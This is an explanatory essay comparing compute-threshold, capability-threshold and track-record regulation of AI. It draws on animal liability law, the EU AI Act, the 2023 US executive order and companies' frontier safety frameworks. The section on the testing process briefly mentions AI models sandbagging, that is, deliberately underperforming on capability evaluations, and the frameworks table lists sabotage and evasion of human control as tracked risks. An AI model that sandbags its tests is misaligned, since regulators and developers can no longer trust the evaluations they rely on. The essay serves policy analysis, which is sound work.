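# Regulating AI by inherent dangerousness or by observed track record

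## Two grounds for regulating a dangerous thing

AI regulation uses laws and official rules to place duties on the people who build, sell or use artificial intelligence (AI). Each duty needs a trigger, the fact that brings it into force. Lawmakers can choose a fact about the system itself, such as the amount of computing that went into it or the abilities it shows in tests. This is classification in advance (*ex ante*), because the duty applies before the system has harmed anyone. Under record-based regulation (*ex post*), they instead choose a fact about what the system has done, and impose or tighten duties only after someone has shown harm.

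For most of the internet's history, governments preferred to wait for digital services to break the law before acting. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2024) traces this approach to the 1990s, when legislators decided that providers should answer for actual breaches and not for failing to foresee them. Nuclear technology and human cloning were among the few fields where societies limited development in advance. Kretschmer and colleagues see the European Union's AI Act as a radical departure from this approach and would rather rely on liability.

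Judges in England and other common law countries had to make this choice about animals long before computers existed.

### The tiger and the dog

Ordinarily, a person who injures somebody by accident owes compensation only if they were careless, or "negligent" in legal terms. Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness, only that the defendant's animal, explosives or chemicals did the damage, and excellent precautions are no defence.

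Someone who keeps a tiger is strictly liable for injuries it causes from the day they get it. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 461. Strict Liability for Injury Caused by Wild Animal* (2024) instructs jurors that such keepers are responsible "no matter how carefully they guard or restrain their animals". Courts have also applied the rule to keepers of lions, bears, elephants, wolves and monkeys. Liability depends on the category of animal, and the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American common law quoted in Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*, defines a wild animal as one that belongs to a category that people have not generally domesticated and that is likely to injure someone unless restrained.

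*The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability* (Simons, 2009) quotes an older Restatement's example of a tame bear on a public highway. The keeper must pay anyone the bear mauls, however good its temper and whatever precautions the keeper took. But if the bear escapes and falls asleep on the road, and a careful driver hits it in the dark, the keeper is liable to the driver only if negligent, because strict liability covers only the kind of harm that makes bears dangerous.

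Dogs fall under the scienter rule, from the Latin for "knowingly". According to UBC Wiki's *Keeping dangerous animals*, a Canadian teaching text, a victim in British Columbia must prove that the defendant owned the animal, that the animal had shown a propensity to cause this type of harm, and that the owner knew of the propensity. The dog's own history thus establishes that it is dangerous, as species does for a tiger.

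The adage that every dog is entitled to one bite is only roughly accurate, because an owner can be liable even if the dog has never bitten anybody. In *Flanders v. Goodfellow* (2025), a dog slipped past its owner at the door and bit a postal carrier in the shoulder as she was handing over a package. Nobody could point to an earlier bite, but two other postal workers, who had delivered there over several years, swore that the dog used to snarl, slam into the window and try to bite them through the glass. The lower courts dismissed the claim because nothing proved that the owners had seen this behavior. The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, revived the claim. Growling, snapping or baring teeth can reveal a dangerous tendency, and an owner who should have known of the tendency is treated the same as one who did.

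An owner can also have to pay for a first bite when the dog had given no earlier sign of danger. Victims in most American states can sue for ordinary negligence, and the New York judges allowed such suits again in the same decision, overruling their own 2006 precedent. *Table of Dog Bite Strict Liability Statutes* (Wisch and Conley, 2025) lists about 36 states that go further, with statutes that make owners pay even if the dog never seemed dangerous. Under the Restatement, an owner who knew or had reason to know of a dog's dangerous tendency is strictly liable only for harm that results from that tendency.

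The New York court changed course partly because dog owners whose liability depended on what they knew or should have known had "little reason to familiarize themselves with any potential proclivities" of the animal. An AI developer who faces duties only after somebody has demonstrated a danger has a similar incentive not to look for one.

The reasons for treating tigers and dogs differently are partly about fairness. Many people keep dogs and so impose modest risks on one another, while the few people who keep tigers impose a serious risk on neighbours who impose nothing comparable in return. There is also an economic reason, which is that courts are bad at judging whether someone should have kept a tiger at all, and strict liability makes the keeper consider that question. Simons finds most of the Restatement's reasons plausible, and adds that they would justify wider strict liability than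 the Restatement endorses.

### From animals to AI models

In *Digital Analogues (Intro)*, Scherer (2016) suggested that courts might treat especially risky systems, such as autonomous weapons, like wild animals, and treat systems that seem innocuous or have a proven safety record like domestic ones. The suggestion is sensible, but it combines a judgement about what a system is with one about what it has done, and the two can conflict. In Scherer's own example, a pet wolf named Fang is perfectly tame until the day it escapes and kills two of a neighbour's chickens, and the owner is liable despite Fang's excellent record.

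Later writers have argued for each ground. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, would place AI under strict liability as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting, because its creators admit that they do not know what it is capable of. Under the Restatement, an activity belongs in that category only if it is not in common use and creates a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care. AI seems to fit the first condition poorly, because people use it every day at work and at home. Nichols, in a note for the *William & Mary Business Law Review*, prefers the law of animals, particularly dogs.

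*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers how the approach in England's Animals Act 1971 could apply to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Under the Act, strict liability depends on whether the animal belongs to a dangerous species and on what its keeper knew. An AI agent might count as the dangerous kind if it lacks safeguards. But if the agent has never behaved dangerously before, its user knew of no danger and escapes liability.

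All these proposals concern who pays after an injury. A regulator can also use the same two grounds to decide, for example, when a company must test a model, report on it or take it off the market. But AI models can't be classed as dangerous by species, as tigers can. Two models can look alike from the outside and differ greatly in what they can do, so a rule about dangerous models needs some measurable proxy for danger.

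One such stand-in is training compute. A model is a program whose behaviour comes from training, in which computers adjust the model's internal numbers (its parameters) using a very large set of examples. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of examples, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission chose this measure because developers can estimate it fairly easily, but concedes that it is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

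A capability is something a model can do, such as finding exploitable flaws in software, and a capability evaluation is a test for it. A threshold is the point at which extra duties or safeguards begin. A compute threshold is set by the amount of compute used in training, while a capability threshold is set by a specified ability, such as giving real help in making a biological weapon. Most of the argument is about frontier models, which are general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time.

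Track records consist mainly of incidents, events in which an AI system caused harm. A near miss is an event in which the system could have caused harm but did not. The dog hurling itself at the window was something like a near miss, and the New York court let it count as evidence.

### Four triggers and when they can fire

A rule based on planned compute can apply before training starts. Developers have to set aside computing resources in advance, so they can tell well before a model is finished whether it will cross a compute threshold. The AI Act relies on this point in its preamble (*Recital 112*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). At that stage, a regulator can know who is training the model and how large the training run will be, but even the developer can only forecast what the model will be able to do.

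A model can be tested once it exists, and its developer can act on the results before release. Some developers have published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies that set out which capabilities call for which safeguards. Test results give the regulator evidence about the particular model, whereas the law of wild animals relies on evidence about the species. An evaluation that finds a dangerous ability is strong evidence that the model has it. If the evaluation finds nothing, the model may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to elicit it.

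A regulator can measure a developer's size at any point in this sequence, because revenue and research spending appear in the company's accounts every year, whether or not it is building a new model. Accounts indicate which companies could afford to build a frontier model and which could afford supervision, but not whether a given model is dangerous. A rule based only on size would miss a small company with an unusually capable model.

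Harm normally comes after release. By then a regulator can learn what went wrong in real use, which no test fully reproduces, although it may still be hard to trace an injury to a particular model. The regulator also has fewer remedies by then. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, copies sit on machines the developer does not control, and according to the same recital of the AI Act, compliance measures may be harder to carry out after an open-source release.

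Apart from size, then, each later trigger gives the regulator better evidence and less time to use it.

### The trigger and the duty

Much of the disagreement over what should trigger regulation is really about the duties it would impose. Regulation before training sounds drastic to people who imagine a licence requirement, but mild to those who imagine only a letter. Dog law distinguishes triggers from duties. The same bite can oblige an owner to pay compensation and, separately, lead a local government to declare the dog dangerous. Wisch and Conley explain that this declaration may bring a leash requirement, compulsory insurance or, at the extreme, an order to destroy the dog.

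The AI Act imposes a light duty at an early stage. Under *Article 51* in the European Commission's online text, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. *Article 52* in the same edition requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition or learning that the model will meet it. In the notification, the developer may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. A mistaken classification at this stage creates some paperwork, at least until heavier duties follow.

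*Article 93* lets the European Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model where "necessary and appropriate". The Commission may open a dialogue with the developer first. Withdrawal and recall are severe measures that come late, since they apply only to a model already on the market, but the Commission does not have to wait for someone to be harmed before requesting them.

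A light early duty can also supply the evidence for a heavier one later. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of models in the AI Act's systemic-risk class must evaluate them and must track and report serious incidents. Classifying models in advance therefore produces test results and an incident record. A government that imposed no duties before the first harm would have to rely on victims, journalists and voluntary disclosure by companies for its record.

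### Whose record?

A record can belong to a single model, to its developer or to a whole class of systems. The scienter rule depends on the individual dog's record. Ontario moved from individuals to a class in 2005. After a series of violent attacks, the province banned people from acquiring pit bulls and made existing owners neuter and muzzle theirs, according to UBC Wiki. The muzzling requirement applied even to dogs that had never hurt anyone. The rule for tigers presumably also rests on the record of a class, though a very old one, since people learned that tigers are dangerous from what tigers did.

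Regulators have no such long experience with AI. A new model has no record in public use on the day it is released. Its developer may have a record, but from earlier and usually weaker models. The record of the model's class depends on which models are included, and if the newest one can do something that none of its predecessors could, their clean record covers only systems without that ability.

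The two approaches differ most when there is a capability jump, a rise in a dangerous ability well ahead of the earlier trend. A regulator who relies on track records has no evidence to act on until somebody is harmed, and then needs more time to bring a binding restriction into effect. A regulator who classifies models in advance may have set a threshold that misses the dangerous model and restricts harmless ones. The choice between the approaches depends heavily on which failure is worse when a dangerous ability has appeared but has not yet hurt anyone.

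## The case for classifying models by training compute

To regulate AI models before they hurt people, regulators need a fact about each model that they can check early. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons for not waiting until harm occurs. Dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, and developers may overlook them until after release. Once a model is in wide use, nobody can reliably stop people from misusing it. Models can also spread quickly, which makes it hard to hold anyone to account.

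Because dangerous capabilities may go unnoticed at first, "Frontier AI Regulation" (2023) defines a frontier model as one that *could* have them. The precautions it proposes, such as risk assessments and outside scrutiny before release, have to begin before anybody knows whether the model is dangerous. To identify frontier models, the paper suggests starting with those trained with more compute than any earlier model, which in 2023 meant about 10^26 FLOP. It acknowledges that its definition is too imprecise for a statute, and that good data or new algorithms can also produce a leading model.

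The paper has 24 authors, several of them at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and notes that not all of them endorse every claim. One of them, Sara Hooker, published a critique of compute thresholds the following year. Heim and Koessler (2024) replied to it with a fuller defence in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argue that regulators should use compute to decide which models to examine, but seldom to decide what developers must then do about them.

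### Counting the operations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token of training text, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. This gives the usual estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

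Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Training one with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Both models are far above 10^23 FLOP, which the European Commission's 2025 guidelines use as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. Under the AI Act, their developers would ordinarily have to provide some documentation and adopt a copyright policy. Only the larger model is above 10^25, the threshold for the Act's systemic-risk class, and neither reaches 10^26, the threshold in the 2023 US executive order. The smaller model is modestly below the systemic-risk threshold and would have crossed it if its developer had trained the same design on 24 trillion tokens.

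A regulator can check such a figure by counting chips. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. To reach 10^25 FLOP, a developer would need about 5,300 of them for ten weeks, and more in practice, because chips rarely run at full speed. In a 2025 report for the European Commission, *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues discuss comparing the two estimates to verify what a developer declares. Undeclared training runs are harder to find, and for these they consider monitoring large computing clusters and protecting whistleblowers.

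Training compute is simple to estimate, but people disagree about what to count. After the large initial run, called pre-training, developers refine a model with further training, called fine-tuning. The preamble of the AI Act counts both, along with the compute used to generate artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because research on the effects of scale concerns pre-training, fine-tuning usually used only about 1% as much compute, and developers fine-tune the same model many times.

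Yet Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that such later improvements can raise a model's capabilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. If so, a threshold based on pre-training alone misses one of the cheapest ways to make a model more capable. They suggest leaving a margin by setting the threshold lower, perhaps by a factor of ten. In 2024 they also expected that later improvements would not let a model skip several generations of pre-training. Their case depends a good deal on that forecast, because a tenfold margin only helps if the gains stay within it.

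### Why compute and not something else

Heim and Koessler acknowledge that compute is "a very crude proxy for risk". More compute tends to lower a model's loss, a measure of its errors in prediction. Models with lower loss tend to have more abilities, and a more capable model can do more damage if somebody misuses it or if people rely on it and it fails. Each of these relationships is imprecise. Larger models have done worse on a few tasks, and abilities sometimes seem to improve suddenly while loss falls smoothly. Risk also depends on how many people want to do harm and how well everyone else can defend themselves.

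The main argument for classifying models by training compute is that every alternative has drawbacks. A regulator can count a model's users only after release. Capability evaluations come closer to measuring danger, but they need a model to test and take a lot of work, and developers can choose the tests that suit them. Parameter counts are easy to obtain but also easy to manipulate, because developers can prune parameters without necessarily making the model less capable. "Effective compute" adjusts training compute for improvements in algorithms, but researchers have not agreed how to calculate it, and Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use it yet.

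Developers know a training run's compute in advance, so they can tighten security before they have a valuable model to steal. Cloud providers can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. With a given training method, developers cannot cut compute to stay under a threshold without getting a weaker model, but they may be able to lower a benchmark score with little loss of real ability.

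Better methods let developers reach the same level of capability with less compute. Heim and Koessler class this as gradual progress rather than evasion, which is fair to the developers, but the regulator misses the model in either case.

Compute thresholds also spare small companies from regulation, if set high enough. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 rental prices, the computing for a final training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26, excluding staff and earlier experiments. A university laboratory would struggle to pay the first sum, but a well-funded startup might not. The computing a dollar buys on AI chips had been doubling about every two years, so a fixed threshold protects fewer small developers over time.

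*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 essay in the AI policy publication Transformer, argues for using training compute to decide which models to assess for actual risk. It appeared soon after Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, asked whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and computations or on its actual risks. Without a threshold, the essay argues, every new model would need expensive tests for dangerous capabilities. Many startups, unlike large companies, could not afford them, and most of the thousands of tests would cover models that nobody had reason to worry about. The essay acknowledges that testing every model might catch some dangerous ones that a compute threshold would miss.

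### A filter and its blind spot

Transformer suggests setting a training compute threshold between the amount used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and the larger amount expected for its successor. Regulators would have every model above the threshold tested for abilities such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and only the test results could justify restrictions. If regulators found nothing dangerous, they could raise the threshold for the next generation.

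Heim and Koessler derive the same arrangement from the general rule that cruder measures should trigger less burdensome and more provisional duties. A crude measure is enough to require developers to notify a regulator. It is also enough to require some precautions, such as securing the model against theft, as long as developers can drop them once tests show they are unnecessary. They point out that other laws already work this way. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create, although reaching that number does not in itself make a platform dangerous.

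They also want most AI rules to ignore compute altogether, which would give it a much smaller role than critics fear. Bias in hiring depends on how an employer uses a system, copyright infringement can involve a model of any size, and compensation after an injury should not depend on how much computing went into the product.

Transformer calls it hard to imagine that a company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government to hide the training run. The essay gives more weight to the worry raised by o1, a 2024 OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, because such models suggested that pre-training was becoming less decisive. Regulators could respond by also counting the compute used in later training or in answering questions, or by covering any model whose abilities match those of models above the compute threshold. The essay itself calls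 this last option a fudge, and it is a fairly large one, because someone would have to test models below the threshold to find out which ones match.

Any filter can make two kinds of mistake, and later testing corrects only one of them. Tests can clear a harmless model that crosses the compute threshold, though the developer loses some time and money. But nobody has to test a dangerous model that stays below the threshold, so that mistake goes uncorrected. Calling compute "only a first filter" is therefore a good answer to people who fear overregulation, but it does little for people who fear that the threshold will miss dangerous models. How much that second concern matters depends on how often strong models fall below the threshold. When Transformer published its essay, the most capable language models had consistently been those with the most training compute.

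It is not obvious whether the compute threshold should rise or fall over time. As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach a given ability, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but startups and universities also come within its scope, which is a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler expect regulators to raise the threshold if they find that the models they have examined are safe, and think they should reconsider it at least every couple of months.

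### Compute in the EU AI Act

Most of the AI Act does not depend on training compute. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) describes four categories of AI system, based largely on use. Article 5 bans a few practices, including some forms of manipulation and surveillance. High-risk systems, which must meet a set of requirements before sale, include AI safety components in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I) and systems used in eight sensitive areas, such as employment and law enforcement (Annex III). Some other systems only have to meet transparency requirements, and the rest pose minimal or no risk.

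The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models because their developers cannot know everything people will do with them. The stricter rules apply to models with systemic risk, which is roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. A model belongs in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since this is difficult to establish, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

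According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a developer must use evidence about the model's capabilities to rebut the presumption. Training compute therefore determines who carries the burden of proof. Under Article 52 in the European Commission's online edition, the Commission must reject arguments that are too weak, and the model stays in the class.

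The Commission can also place a model in the class when its training compute is below the threshold. It can act on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientific experts, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Heim and Koessler list several of these criteria, including the number of parameters, the quality and quantity of the training data, the model's capabilities, and its reach, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the Union. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. This power allows the Commission to include risky models that the compute threshold misses, but only if somebody notices them.

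Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate their models, report incidents, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and protect the model and its equipment from intruders. Heim and Koessler think a compute threshold alone should not trigger the mitigation and security requirements. They suggest that codes of practice, which explain how to comply, should tie particular safeguards to test results, so that a developer whose model tests as harmless has less to do.

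Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model can become responsible for it too if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For the 405-billion-parameter model above, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is itself more than the systemic-risk threshold. If fine-tuning typically takes about 1% of the original compute, very few modifications will qualify, and some that make a model considerably more capable will not.

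The Commission can change the 10^25 figure without a new law. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. Under the rules on delegated powers in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a change takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months, which can be extended to six. The figure was still 10^25 in the European Commission's edition of the Act as of July 27, 2026, nearly two years after the Act entered into force.

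### What is in force

The 2026 regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed much of the high-risk regime but left the rules for general-purpose models on schedule. The table lists the dates from ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, with the original deadlines where they have changed.

| Rules | What brings a system or model under them | Date of application |
|---|---|---|
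| Original list of banned practices | Use | February 2, 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | Type of model; above 10^25 FLOP, the systemic-risk duties as well | August 2, 2025 |
| Commission's powers to enforce those duties | Same | August 2, 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems for non-consensual sexual imagery and child sexual abuse material | Use, or missing safeguards | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk uses in the eight sensitive areas | Use | December 2, 2027 (originally August 2, 2026) |
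| High-risk AI in regulated products | Product | August 2, 2028 (originally August 2, 2027) |

Developers of the most advanced models therefore had legal duties for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information and access to a model, require a developer to reduce risks, request a withdrawal or recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes these powers as a fallback for when technical discussions with developers are not enough. Most of the relevant companies have signed the code of practice.

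The European Union said it postponed the high-risk rules mainly because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late, as were the national bodies that would check compliance. This is some evidence for using compute as a trigger, since a developer can tell whether its model has crossed 10^25 FLOP without waiting for standards. But the evidence is weak, because the high-risk rules cover far more companies and many different products, and would have been harder to introduce whatever their trigger.

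### The Act's own routes from record to duty

Past harm also counts under the Act. Article 7 lets the Commission add uses to the high-risk list if they fall within one of the eight areas and are at least as risky as the uses already listed. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* gives eleven criteria for judging this. One is how far a system has already caused harm or raised significant concerns, as shown, for example, by reports to national authorities. Others include how severe and how reversible the harm could be, and how much good the system does. A bad record therefore strengthens the case for adding a use, but the Commission can act without one. The article applies from December 2, 2027, along with the other rules for high-risk uses on the list.

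The Commission's first review of the lists covered 3,791 incidents collected from January 2024 to May 2025 by a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The Commission proposed no additions to the high-risk list, and many member states thought changes were premature before the existing rules applied. It flagged a possible gap in the bans, which did not cover systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. Legislators banned these systems two months later, citing their widespread use. Although the statute mostly classifies in advance, they added this ban in response to harm that people had already suffered.

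Article 79 concerns individual systems. A national authority evaluates a system that appears to present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's summary, *Article 79*. An injury is an obvious reason to open a case, but an apparent risk is enough. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority requires the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the operator does too little, the authority can provisionally restrict or prohibit the system and must alert the other member states. This procedure has applied since August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*.

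### The American order of 2023

The United States adopted a compute threshold first, in October 2023, when President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies had to tell the government if they were developing or planning to develop such a model, and report how they protected its weights (the trained parameters) from theft. They also had to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm, and any measures they took in response.

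Heim and Koessler think the order pushed companies to red-team their models and secure the weights, though it required neither, because a developer with nothing to report would look irresponsible. They regard this as close to the proper use of a compute threshold, since crossing it brought reporting and scrutiny but left release decisions to the company.

The American threshold of 10^26 operations was ten times higher than the European one. In July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above it, so the order was aimed at the next generation. By then, at least one model available in the EU had officially crossed the European threshold of 10^25, and outside estimates put several others above it, including GPT-4. A high threshold focuses regulation on the few models whose abilities are least predictable, but it may miss dangerous models below it. The EU's lower threshold also covers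 models that people already use, some of which may turn out to be harmless.

For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses, the order set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations. Heim and Koessler are unsure that this makes sense. Specialised biological tools need roughly a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, so a low threshold could cover many laboratories. For tools that predict protein structure, data quality also matters much more than for general-purpose models, and researchers know much less about what additional compute achieves. The argument for compute as a filter is therefore weaker for biological models, even though biological weapons are among the harms its supporters worry about most.

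Both thresholds were provisional. The order instructed the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, so in principle the American threshold was as easy to change as the European one. But its legal basis was less secure. The reporting duties rested on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, including the power to demand information from companies. Congress had passed no statute on frontier models, so a later president could remove the duties without its approval. Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, though state legislators later put the 10^26 figure into their own laws.

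## The case for classifying models by tested capability

Training compute matters to a regulator only because it helps predict what a model will be able to do. Once the model exists, testers can look for dangerous abilities directly, and supporters of capability thresholds think safeguards should depend on the results. A small model that can break into hospital networks needs restrictions, while an enormous one that cannot hack or help make weapons may need very few.

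Test results also help developers choose safeguards. If a model can help with biological weapons, its developer can block questions about dangerous pathogens. If it can hack, the developer can limit who uses it for security work. Knowing that a model was trained with 10^25 FLOP doesn't indicate which of these safeguards it needs. Capability thresholds should also need less revision than compute thresholds, which have to change as algorithms improve, because real help in making a nerve agent is equally dangerous whatever the model cost to build.

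### From tolerable risk to a tested ability

Capability is still a stand-in for risk, though a closer one than compute. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, define risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. Regulators in older industries set limits on that combination, called risk thresholds. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

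Koessler and colleagues explain how a similar limit for AI could lead to a capability threshold. Somebody first decides how much risk is tolerable. Experts then build a risk model, which traces the steps by which an AI model could contribute to a harm, such as terrorists obtaining a biological weapon. They use it to work out the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and which safeguards would bring the risk back down. That level becomes the capability threshold, and developers test whether their models reach it.

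A calculation with invented numbers shows how the parts fit together. Suppose that society will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a model leads to an additional successful biological attack. Suppose also that 20 groups attempt an attack each year, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without the model. The added risk is roughly:

number of groups using the model × (chance of success with it − chance without it)

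To stay within the limit, the model can raise each of the 20 groups' chance by at most 0.0001 ÷ 20, or 5 in a million, from 10 in a million to 15. If safeguards keep 18 of the groups from using the model, it can raise the chance of each of the other two by up to 50 in a million, to 60. A model with better safeguards can therefore be more capable and still stay within the limit.

Nobody knows the real numbers. If 200 groups were trying instead of 20, the permitted increase without safeguards would fall to one in two million, far too small for any experiment to detect. Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the only basis for a decision. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

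Koessler and colleagues still want companies to write down how much risk they accept, partly because this makes it harder to decide later that whatever risk has emerged is acceptable. But a numerical limit gives a company a reason to produce low risk estimates, and choosing the limit means weighing benefits against possible deaths. The researchers think regulators ultimately have the most legitimacy to make that choice.

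At a summit in South Korea in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated. They could define these thresholds by capability, and companies have mostly done so. When Koessler and colleagues wrote, no company appeared to have a clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm it would accept. Most frameworks thus start from an ability that experts find alarming rather than from an acceptable level of risk, and it is unclear whether the resulting thresholds keep risk at a level the public would accept.

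### How a safety framework works

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. Eleven other companies had published their own by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Anthropic (2026) describes its 2023 framework as an attempt to address risks that did not yet exist but could emerge rapidly.

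A framework begins by naming an ability. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model reaches one threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, produce and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches a higher threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapon, if a well-funded team could use it instead of having to recruit one of the few hundred leading specialists.

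The developer then tests for the ability, usually starting with the methods that need the fewest resources. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, describes three methods. In a relative assessment, testers compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the developer considers safe. If the new model consistently scores lower in biology, they can usually stop there. Otherwise they may check for a skill whose absence holds attackers back, such as the ability to guide a novice through laboratory procedures. In the most demanding method, novices attempt a harmless version of an attack's key steps, some with the model and some without it, and testers compare their success rates.

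A model can also score low because it refused questions it could have answered, or because it deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers try to exclude both explanations, but some doubt usually remains, so a framework needs a safety margin. For example, it could require safeguards as soon as testers cannot rule out that the model has reached the threshold. Without a rule like this, a developer could benefit from vague or badly designed tests.

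Safeguards have to prevent both misuse of the product and theft of the weights. For the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic promises at least its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These include classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges, with exemptions for trusted users. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find ways around the classifiers and uses security controls to protect the weights.

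Finally, someone has to decide whether to release the model. The Frontier Model Forum explains that some frameworks only require the developer to put the listed safeguards in place, while others also require it to assess the remaining risk. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the decision. The board and a separate trust must also approve the release if the argument for it depends heavily on other companies' models being dangerous too.

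### Three frameworks compared

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all test for dangerous abilities and attach safeguards to the results, but they watch for different dangers.

| Framework | Abilities with thresholds | What follows when a model reaches one | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.4, July 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons (two levels), sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Anthropic's own planned safeguards, with stronger ones recommended for the whole industry | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
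| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement | At the High level, safeguards before release; at the Critical level, during development as well | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3, September 2025) | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking, harmful manipulation, AI research, evasion of human control | Review of a written safety argument before release | Internal governance bodies |

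OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels for each ability: High, which is enough to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, which is enough to open up unprecedented ones. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its main ones, so that testers should get a warning before a model becomes dangerous.

Anthropic's list does not include hacking. Williams and Freund report that the February 2026 revision removed the policy's references to cyber operations, which Anthropic had been assessing but had never made a formal category. They guess that the company no longer thought such operations likely to cause a catastrophe. Hacking then advanced more alarmingly than any other dangerous ability in 2026, and the July version still has no threshold for it. Anthropic can restrict a model for reasons not on the list, but a capability threshold covers only dangers that someone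 has named, while a compute threshold covers a powerful model whatever it is good at.

Companies can also rewrite their thresholds. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had promised not to release any model it judged to present more than a medium risk. In 2025 it revised this policy to allow the release of high-risk models with appropriate safeguards, and said it would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

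### The promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy called for more than safeguards. PC Gamer quotes the company as saying it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if development outpaced its safety procedures. Anthropic dropped this commitment in its February 2026 revision.

Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what all the leading developers do. If one stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated its own commitments, which hold regardless of what its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. It moved security strong enough to keep foreign governments from stealing the weights, for example, into the recommendations.

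Another reason, Williams and Freund report, is that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. This matters for any system of this kind, since a developer that evaluates its own models will be under the most pressure to find nothing when a positive result would cost it the most.

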